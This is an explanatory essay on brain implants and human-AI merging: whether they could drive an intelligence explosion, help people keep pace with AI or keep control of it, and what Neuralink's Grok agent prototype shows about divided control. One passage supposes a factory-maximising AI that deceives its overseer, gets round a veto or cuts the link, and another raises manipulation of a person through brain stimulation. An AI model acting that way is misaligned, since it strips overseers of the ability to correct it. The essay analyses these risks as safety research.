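When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, although growth never stops. When p is 1, ability doubles at regular intervals, here about every seven years. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation gives an infinite value after a finite time (20 years for p = 1.5). Nothing real becomes infinite, so some physical limit would have to slow growth before then.

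Chalmers describes an extreme case in which a computer designs faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This corresponds to p = 2. Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* also considers the opposite outcome, in which hardware performance levels off because engineers can't automate the increasingly complex work of hardware design.

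To estimate p for people with implants, researchers would need to know how fast implants improve at two different levels of the designers' ability:

p = ln(ratio of the two rates) / ln(ratio of the two abilities)

If implants made their designers 20% more able and progress then ran 20% faster, p would be 1. If progress ran only 5% faster, p would be about 0.27. Without a measured improvement in ability from implants, p can't be calculated, because the ability ratio is 1 and the formula divides by its logarithm, which is 0.

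Past progress doesn't help answer this question, because the engineers who made it had no implants and relied on ordinary tools, money and staff. Early results might not help much either, because after one year the three curves in the table differ by only about half a percentage point, which no test of human ability could detect.

The value of p also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers notes that if the explosion argument succeeds on one measure, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of it. If a pair's score doubles every seven years, p is 1. But the logarithm of that score rises by the same amount every seven years, so on a logarithmic scale p is 0 for the same pair doing the same work. A claim about p is therefore meaningful only for a fixed measure, such as how quickly the pair can solve a set of new problems.

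### The part that stays at human speed

Suppose that a fraction s of the work can't go any faster, and that an amplifier makes everything else go a times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/a)

However large a becomes, this can't exceed 1/s. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program.

Suppose a person spends 20% of their time on input and output, and the other 80% on thinking that the link doesn't speed up. A link ten times as fast would make the whole job 1.22 times as fast, and an infinitely fast link would make it 1.25 times as fast.

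An amplifier that took over more of the work could do better. In 1957, Licklider tried to record how he spent the hours he regarded as work. He found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking for information, calculating and plotting graphs. He once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, each of which measured noise differently. He spent several hours converting the figures so that he could compare them, after which he saw what he needed in a few seconds.

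If a machine had done all this preparation instantly, s would have been 0.15, and Licklider could have worked at most 6.7 times as fast. A machine that did the preparation ten times as fast as he did would have made him about 4.3 times as fast overall. However, he studied only himself, and he hoped he wasn't typical. Ordinary computers have also taken over much of this work since 1957, so an implant can't provide that part of the gain to someone who can already plot a graph in a second.

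The 1/s limit applies to doing the same work faster, which may not be the main benefit. Licklider was embarrassed to find that he chose what to attempt largely by how much clerical work it involved, not by whether he was clever enough. A machine that let him take on a problem he would otherwise have avoided might have helped him more than working 6.7 times faster. This benefit is hard to quantify, but a person would still have to understand the new problem at human speed.

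If I stands for the pair's speed, the limit fits into the growth equation like this:

dI/dt = k · I^p · (1 − sI)

When I reaches 1/s, the bracketed term is zero and growth stops, whatever the value of p. With s at 0.15, even a pair with p = 1.5 would level off at 6.7 times its original speed. To go further, the pair would have to reduce s, either by making the brain think faster or by handing more of the thinking to the machine.

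Chalmers similarly expects biological processing and the brain's architecture to impose limits, and suspects that enhancement that keeps a biological core will be "at best a first stage" in an intelligence explosion. In *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), he says that matching nonbiological systems in the long run would probably mean giving up that core entirely. People might replace the brain part by part, or scan it and run the result on a computer, so the outcome would no longer be a person coupled to a computer.

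### Two years against four months

Greater intelligence can't speed up some of the work, because that work isn't thinking. Neuralink's LINK trial, for example, should take about 24 months for each participant. AI developers can release several new models in that time.

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. If that continues, it will double six times during a 24-month trial, a 64-fold increase. A model that could manage a 16-hour task at the start could manage one of about 1,000 hours by the end, or roughly six months of full-time work.

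The horizon's growth rate is uncertain. METR, which publishes the best-known measurements, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every 196 days since 2019. Over 24 months, the horizon would grow nearly 300-fold at the faster rate and about 13-fold at the slower one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the horizon that requires success 80% of the time.

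It is also unclear whether the trend is continuing. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, a level the best models had already reached. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam saw no improvement on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027. A longer horizon also isn't the same as greater intelligence, and being able to do tasks 64 times as long doesn't make a model 64 times as clever.

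The comparison somewhat understates how quickly implants can improve, because companies can upgrade their software without new surgery, as Neuralink did for Noland Arbaugh. A company can also begin testing its next device before the last trial ends. But a device with more electrodes, or electrodes in a new part of the brain, still needs an operation and a long period of observation.

A fixed delay also rules out the ever-shorter cycles that Chalmers describes. If every generation of implants needs a two-year trial before the next can begin, ten generations take at least 20 years, even if the designers become so clever that design takes no time. They might find quicker ways to test some things, perhaps by simulation, but showing directly that an implant is safe after two years would still take two years.

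### One mind, a network or a machine

A single enhanced person would struggle to start an intelligence explosion, because building implants takes many specialists. If one engineer does 5% of the work on a new implant, making her infinitely fast would speed up the project by only about 5%. She couldn't easily learn everyone else's job. Good estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which over 80 years is about one every four minutes, day and night. A commenter in *SRG 4* says that even someone far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann wouldn't have time to become an expert in every field.

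A network of enhanced people could share the work. Engelbart's 1962 report contains an imaginary demonstration in which a character called Joe describes such a team. Joe says three augmented people seem to be more than three times as effective as one, and perhaps ten times as effective as three people without computers, though Engelbart invented these figures for the demonstration. Each member keeps their own technical terms, the computer substitutes the equivalent terms for the others, and all three work on a shared set of arguments at the same time.

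Joe's team uses screens and keyboards. *SRG 4* summarises Bostrom's suggestions for making groups more capable, which include better communication, better incentives, less bureaucracy and better ways to pool information. It adds writing, printing and currency as inventions that made organisations smarter in the past. None of these requires access to anyone's brain, and the brain-to-brain links that researchers have tested carry far less information than speech.

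A version of the 1/s limit also applies to large groups. If 10% of a project must be done in sequence, adding people can speed it up at most tenfold. Coordination also adds work, since ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk and 100 people form 4,950. A network can still achieve things that no individual could, as science does, but to count as a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, it would have to work as one intellect in nearly every field. One commenter in the discussion thinks organisations can't become much more intelligent than they already are, while another sees no upper limit for a team with ever better AI.

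Enhanced people could also build a superintelligent AI sooner than others would. Good expected something like this. He thought close partnerships between people and machines would achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants for further development. This route requires much less amplification, because the people don't have to become superintelligent or keep improving. They only have to speed up the work until the AI can continue it without them.

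Suppose the remaining research would take ten years, and amplified researchers work 1.25 times as fast. They would finish in eight years, or in nine if their amplifiers arrived only after five years. Implants for healthy people may well arrive too late to save even one year. AI tools have already raised the output of the developers that He and colleagues studied, who use ordinary keyboards. Higher output doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, but this is much closer to Engelbart's loop than anything an implant has done, because programmers are using AI to write software, some of which helps to build the next AI.

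### Has the person been amplified?

A person and an AI system connected by an implant could also become superintelligent as a pair because the AI became superintelligent. Whenever the AI improves, the pair can do more, without any change to the electrodes or the brain. The pair's score might then rise a thousandfold while the person does the same things as before.

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to record everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. Clark and Chalmers say he knew the address before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Chalmers later listed extended minds of this kind among the possible routes to greater-than-human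 intelligence.

By this standard, a constantly available AI might be part of its user's mind, and its abilities would be the user's own. But not all of Clark and Chalmers's reasons for counting the notebook apply to an AI. Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents without checking. He also wrote the entries himself, after accepting them as true, though Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that this earlier acceptance was necessary. The user has never considered an AI's new proof, let alone accepted it. If they trust the proof without checking it, they can't catch its mistakes, and catching mistakes is one of the main things a person can contribute.

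Researchers can measure what a person adds to a human–AI pair, wherever the person's mind ends. In a removal test, they have the AI do the task alone and compare its result with the pair's. In the experiments on advice from AI, removing the person would have made bird identification much less accurate but slightly improved the detection of fake hotel reviews. The AI amplified both groups in Engelbart's sense, but only the people identifying birds made the pair more accurate than the AI alone.

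Removing the person can overstate how much their thinking contributes to a human–AI hybrid. In *SRG 4*, one commenter said that most of such a hybrid's superintelligence would come from the AI. Another agreed, but replied that without human initiative those abilities would never be used. If so, removing the person would leave the machine idle, but so would removing someone who only pressed a start button. Researchers should therefore also try replacing the person with somebody else, or with a fixed list of goals. If the results are just as good, the hybrid needed someone to give it a goal, but not that particular person's thinking.

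Licklider also foresaw that the contributions of people and computers might blend too completely to separate neatly. If a person and a computer both recalled the same useful precedent and reached the same decision, removing either would change nothing, although both had done the work. Researchers would therefore need to test them on many problems, including some that the AI gets wrong.

A fair test should also compare the person and AI together with the best system that anyone can build without the person. In Engelbart's imaginary demonstration, the computer sometimes directs the work, asking Joe a series of questions and using his answers to define a new concept. If Joe left, the computer would get stuck at the first question. But engineers might be able to write a program that answered the questions instead, as chess programmers did when they automated the choice between engines.

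A person who passes the test with one AI may fail it with a better one. Suppose the person adds 10 points to whatever the AI scores alone. With an AI that scores 20, they account for a third of the total. With one that scores 1,000, they account for about 1%, and the pair is superintelligent only because the AI is. If the person instead multiplied the AI's ability, for instance by choosing problems that made its work twice as valuable, removing them would halve the result however good the AI became. Repeating the test with each new generation of AI would distinguish the two cases, because the percentage lost by removing the person would keep falling in the first and stay the same in the second.

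## Would merging with machines let people keep pace with AI or keep control of it?

Merging with machines is unlikely to let people keep pace with AI, because AI can improve independently of the human brain. It could help people keep control of an AI only if the AI already let them correct it, and even then an implant would mainly speed up supervision.

Elon Musk and Sam Altman expect AI companies to build superintelligence without brain implants, whereas Vinge saw implants as a possible way to produce it. They hope that merging people with it will save humanity from destruction or irrelevance.

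### What Musk and Altman have said

Musk linked Neuralink to the danger of AI from the start. When news of the company broke in 2017, he tweeted that he was making time for it because "existential risk is too high not to", according to International Business Times UK. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He later testified in court that the company's main long-term goal is AI safety, according to AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal*, which briefly summarizes a report in The Verge.

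In a 2024 interview, Fridman's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk argued that even a harmless AI might get bored waiting for people to produce a few words. If an AI can communicate at terabits per second and a person at only a few bits per second, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". Neuralink's long-term aim is therefore to speed up this communication. In Axios' *Elon Musk*, he also gave a political reason, which is to stop governments and large corporations from monopolising intelligence.

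Altman, who runs OpenAI, called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team. Otherwise, people may be only a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. A merge in his sense could happen without an implant, for example through a close friendship with a chatbot, and he thought phones and social media had already begun the process.

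Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with $252 million, according to Observer. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, called a device that helps people imagine and understand more "equally important as AGI itself" in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI wrote that BCIs will give everyone a natural way to interact with AI, with software interpreting their intent from noisy signals. In these January statements, neither Blania nor OpenAI claimed that the device would protect anyone from AI.

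The grander version of the merger idea still appears in *The Merge*, Vance's November 2026 cover story for LIFE magazine. Vance presents Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, as the start of a new era in which human and artificial intelligence become one, and writes that he would have AI "fused right into his brain". But Arbaugh's implant only lets him control a cursor, and whatever an AI tells him still reaches him through his eyes and ears.

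### Three claims under one name

The word "merge" covers several claims that need separate arguments. The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021), borrows a useful division from an essay by a writer called Robbo. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue, and a BCI might help with it in three ways:

- Enhancement: smarter people could work out how to align AI.
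- Merge: people joined to an AI could share its power and direct it.
- Alignment aid: data from people's brains could teach an AI what they value.

niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, but searched for a full account of how a BCI would make AI turn out well and didn't find one.

### Smarter people against the clock

An implant might let researchers look up facts in mid-conversation, remember more reliably, or hold 11 items in mind instead of seven. They could then solve alignment before anybody built a dangerous AI. A modest improvement might be enough, because they wouldn't have to match the AI's intelligence.

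In 2017 Gizmodo Australia suggested, for the same reason as Vinge, that enhancement could advance faster than AI. That now looks wrong, because AI has improved enormously since then and no implant has yet improved a healthy person's reasoning.

AI developers could use the implants too. Suppose alignment needs 12 more years of research and a dangerous AI needs 10. If implants make everyone work 1.25 times as fast, alignment takes 9.6 years and the dangerous AI takes 8, so alignment still comes too late. If only alignment researchers have implants, they finish in 9.6 years, shortly before the dangerous AI is built. niplav raises the possibility that a company worried about AI could get far ahead in developing implants and supply them only to people working on alignment. Neuralink would be an odd choice for this now, since Musk's own AI company develops the chatbot Grok.

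It may also matter which abilities improve. Many very intelligent people already build AI that they or others consider dangerous, so niplav suspects that they lack wisdom rather than intelligence. An implant that made them smarter but no more cautious would speed up both the development of AI and the work on controlling it. But if they haven't had time to think through the arguments about risk, greater intelligence might help them do so.

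There is little time for brain implants to help people keep pace with AI or keep control of it. Neuralink hopes to put its device in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025), but enhancing a whole profession of researchers would take much longer.

### Cyborg horses

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to AI development, favour enhancing people because smarter humans might find a way out of the danger. But they don't think enhanced people could keep up with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the attempt to building a cyborg horse in 1908 to compete with the Model T Ford. They argue that a cyborg horse could in principle be as fast as a racing car, but that engineers would build the racing car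 first, even if work on the horse began 20 years before the first mass-market car.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to outdo any ability that an implant provides. If a person could control ten computers by thought, an AI could control a million of them, ten thousand times faster. They also think implant research could make things worse, because if neuroscientists partly worked out how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might borrow the idea before anyone had turned it into a useful implant.

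An analogy with horses can't show how fast brains or implants will improve. niplav reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that an implant that makes someone twice as good at supervising AI gives a fixed advantage, which disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable. If AI's capability doubled every four months, the rate Anthropic estimates for task length, a twofold advantage would last four months and a tenfold one about 13 months, both shorter than Neuralink's two-year trial.

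People don't always need to match a machine's speed to control it, though. A driver can't run at 100 kilometres an hour but can steer a car that goes that fast, because steering takes few decisions, the driver can see the road, and the car has no goals of its own. Whether people could steer a much more capable AI depends on how far these conditions hold for it.

### Would the AI serve the person?

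Musk draws hope from how the brain works. The limbic system, a set of deep structures involved in emotion and basic drives, produces desires for things like food and sex. The cortex is far more intelligent, yet he thinks it spends most of its effort satisfying those desires. Phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two. In Inverse's *Elon Musk Says Neuralink Could Bring A.I. Superintelligence to the Brain*, he suggests that a digital superintelligence could occupy this third layer and coexist peacefully with the cortex. People would remain useful as a "source of will", as he put it in the interview with Fridman.

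If he is right about the brain, being more intelligent doesn't automatically give a system control. But niplav doubts that the comparison applies to AI, because the cortex isn't a separate intelligence with goals that conflict with the limbic system's. The two developed together and neither can live without the other. An AI that a company trained separately could keep running without the person.

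Suppose an AI's only goal is to maximise a factory's output, and a person with an implant can veto its plans. The AI has a reason to deceive the person, get round the veto or cut the connection, because any veto would probably lower the output. A faster connection doesn't remove that reason. Merging is safe only if the AI already shares the person's goals or doesn't resist correction. In that case, whoever trained the AI has already solved the hard part of the problem, and the person could make the same corrections with a keyboard, though more slowly.

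This argument assumes an AI that pursues one goal as far as it can. Real systems may be less single-minded, and an AI whose goals roughly matched the person's might benefit from frequent, quick corrections. A faster link would help most in these intermediate cases, if the person could tell when something was going wrong.

A link that also stimulated the brain would bring a new danger. As niplav points out, people have had plenty of practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but nothing has prepared the brain for an adversary that acts directly on its neurons. A link that only records, like Neuralink's present implant, avoids this danger, but it can't send information into the brain, which is half of what most people mean by merging.

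The writer Tim Urban, whose long 2017 essay niplav considers the most thorough case for merging, expects instead that the AI would stop feeling separate from you. When it solved a problem, you would think "Aha! I got it", just as you say "I'm hungry" and not "my limbic system is hungry". But an AI with goals different from yours could produce the same feeling. People already struggle to judge when an AI is wrong, and someone who couldn't tell its suggestions from their own ideas wouldn't know which ones to check.

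### Teaching AI what people value

Developers already train AI partly on people's judgements. A rater typically sees two answers and picks the better one, which conveys at most one bit. A brain recording might also show how strongly the rater preferred that answer, or unease the rater never mentioned. The AI could then look for the outcomes people would rate most highly. niplav also imagines a person using a BCI to follow an AI's reasoning in real time and objecting to a bad step before the AI acts on it.

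This is probably the most practical of the three ideas. It needs only recording, and the volunteers wouldn't have to be cleverer or faster than anyone else.

However, raters can already report the strength of a preference by choosing a number from one to ten, which conveys up to 3.3 bits with one or two keystrokes. An implant is useful only if it picks up something that people can't or won't report. The brain also doesn't seem to store values in one place, separate from habits and passing desires. Altman, for example, admits in his essay that he found social media very hard to resist, although it made him angrier and less happy. An AI that learned from his brain's reactions might have concluded that he valued it highly, and somebody would have had to ask him to find out that he didn't.

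Researchers could test the idea by training one AI on ratings alone and another on ratings plus brain recordings from the same people, then checking which better predicted the choices those people still endorsed a month later. Collecting the arguments made niplav about 1.5 times as optimistic about research on BCIs for alignment, though still less keen on it than on interpretability, the study of how an AI's internal workings produce its behaviour.

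### "Hey Neuralink"

An existing prototype gives some idea of how control is divided when a person with an implant uses a capable AI. On 29 October 2026, Neuralink described a 72-hour visit by its engineers to a participant in its speech trial who can no longer speak. One of the features they built lets him start an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. NTN24's *Neuralink de Elon Musk lanza novedoso chip que permite la comunicación* (2026), which quotes the company's statement, says that the user thinks of saying "Hey Neuralink", followed by a task. According to Tesla Mag, the agent, a version of Grok, then does the task alone on his computer. The Russian report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) adds that Grok takes control of the operating system to do this.

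Suppose he asks Grok to "move my doctor's appointment to Thursday and tell my wife". He has set the goal, but Grok chooses nearly all the steps: which program to open, which of several free times to take, and how to word the message.

Checking is more complicated, because only he knows whether the decoder understood his request. In another result, Neuralink reported a 5.8% error rate for a participant's first week of speech decoding. If errors fell at random, a ten-word request would contain at least one wrong word about 45% of the time. Grok could often guess the right word from context, but "Tuesday" in place of "Thursday" would still make sense. He could correct that mistake in a text message, but an agent might already have moved the appointment by the time he noticed. If the agent asked him to confirm the request before acting, he would catch most such errors. Tesla Mag's account describes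 quick ways to correct dictated text, but no confirmation step for the agent.

He or his wife could check afterwards whether Grok had done what he asked, at least for a simple task. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), Neuralink has tested these features with one participant and published no detailed figures on speed, accuracy or reliability, so nobody outside the company can yet judge how reliable the system is.

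Another feature from the same visit detects when he wants to speak, so somebody no longer has to press a button to start and stop the decoder. This matters a great deal to a person who can't press buttons, but it also removes a deliberate step, so preventing accidental commands is left to the phrase "Hey Neuralink".

Neuralink presents the agent as an early example of what a faster link between brain and computer would allow. But the request about the appointment is only about 57 bits, at one bit per character, and anyone who can speak could give it to an agent in a few seconds. The prototype restores his access to a tool that other people already have, without giving him more control over it than they have. It does fit Musk's description of people as a source of will, since the person wants something and the machine works out how to get it. Musk also conceded to Fridman that a narrow link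 may help, because people who can say only a little have to decide what matters most.

AI can also take over some of the wording. In 2025, Bradford Smith, a Neuralink user with ALS, had Grok suggest things to say in conversation and draft some of his replies on X. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* asks whether Smith or Musk's software was speaking. If Smith read and approved each draft, the message was his, just as a letter drafted by a secretary is the signer's, though this becomes less true the faster he approves the drafts.

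### Who would own the other end?

Musk hopes that implants will spread the power of AI more widely, but the man in the trial doesn't own Grok. An implant connects its user to an AI that usually runs on a company's computers, and the company could raise the price, change the AI's behaviour or switch it off.

The critic Émile Torres makes a broader version of this objection in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026). Torres asks who would own the machines and who would get to merge, and expects the very rich to keep everyone else out. Torres also argues that the result would no longer be human, because digital minds would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories at will. The second argument is about mind uploading, which Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 he would love to do. It doesn't apply to someone who has an implant and keeps their brain.

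The question of ownership applies to both. Torres's prediction that the rich would exclude everyone else is less convincing, because technology companies usually make more money by selling widely. Mikhail Shapiro of Merge Labs says in the Core Memory interview that the company wants its device to be safe and accessible enough for as many people as possible. Even if the devices were cheap, a few companies could still own the AI, just as a few own the main search engines people use on cheap phones.

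Governments could also misuse the technology. niplav mentions a 2020 essay by a writer called Jack on whether BCIs could help a worldwide totalitarian regime to last. Dictators can't normally tell which of their officials and soldiers are only pretending to be loyal. A device that revealed this might help such a regime survive by making a coup or an uprising much harder to organise, and one that could also stimulate the brain might be used to punish dissent.

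No present implant could let a government read its population's thoughts, since decoders can't yet follow free thought and operating on millions of unwilling people would be impractical. A device that worked without surgery would remove the second obstacle, and Merge Labs is trying to build one. Keeping the recordings on hardware that the wearer controls would make abuse harder, but a government determined to read people's thoughts could ban devices with that protection.
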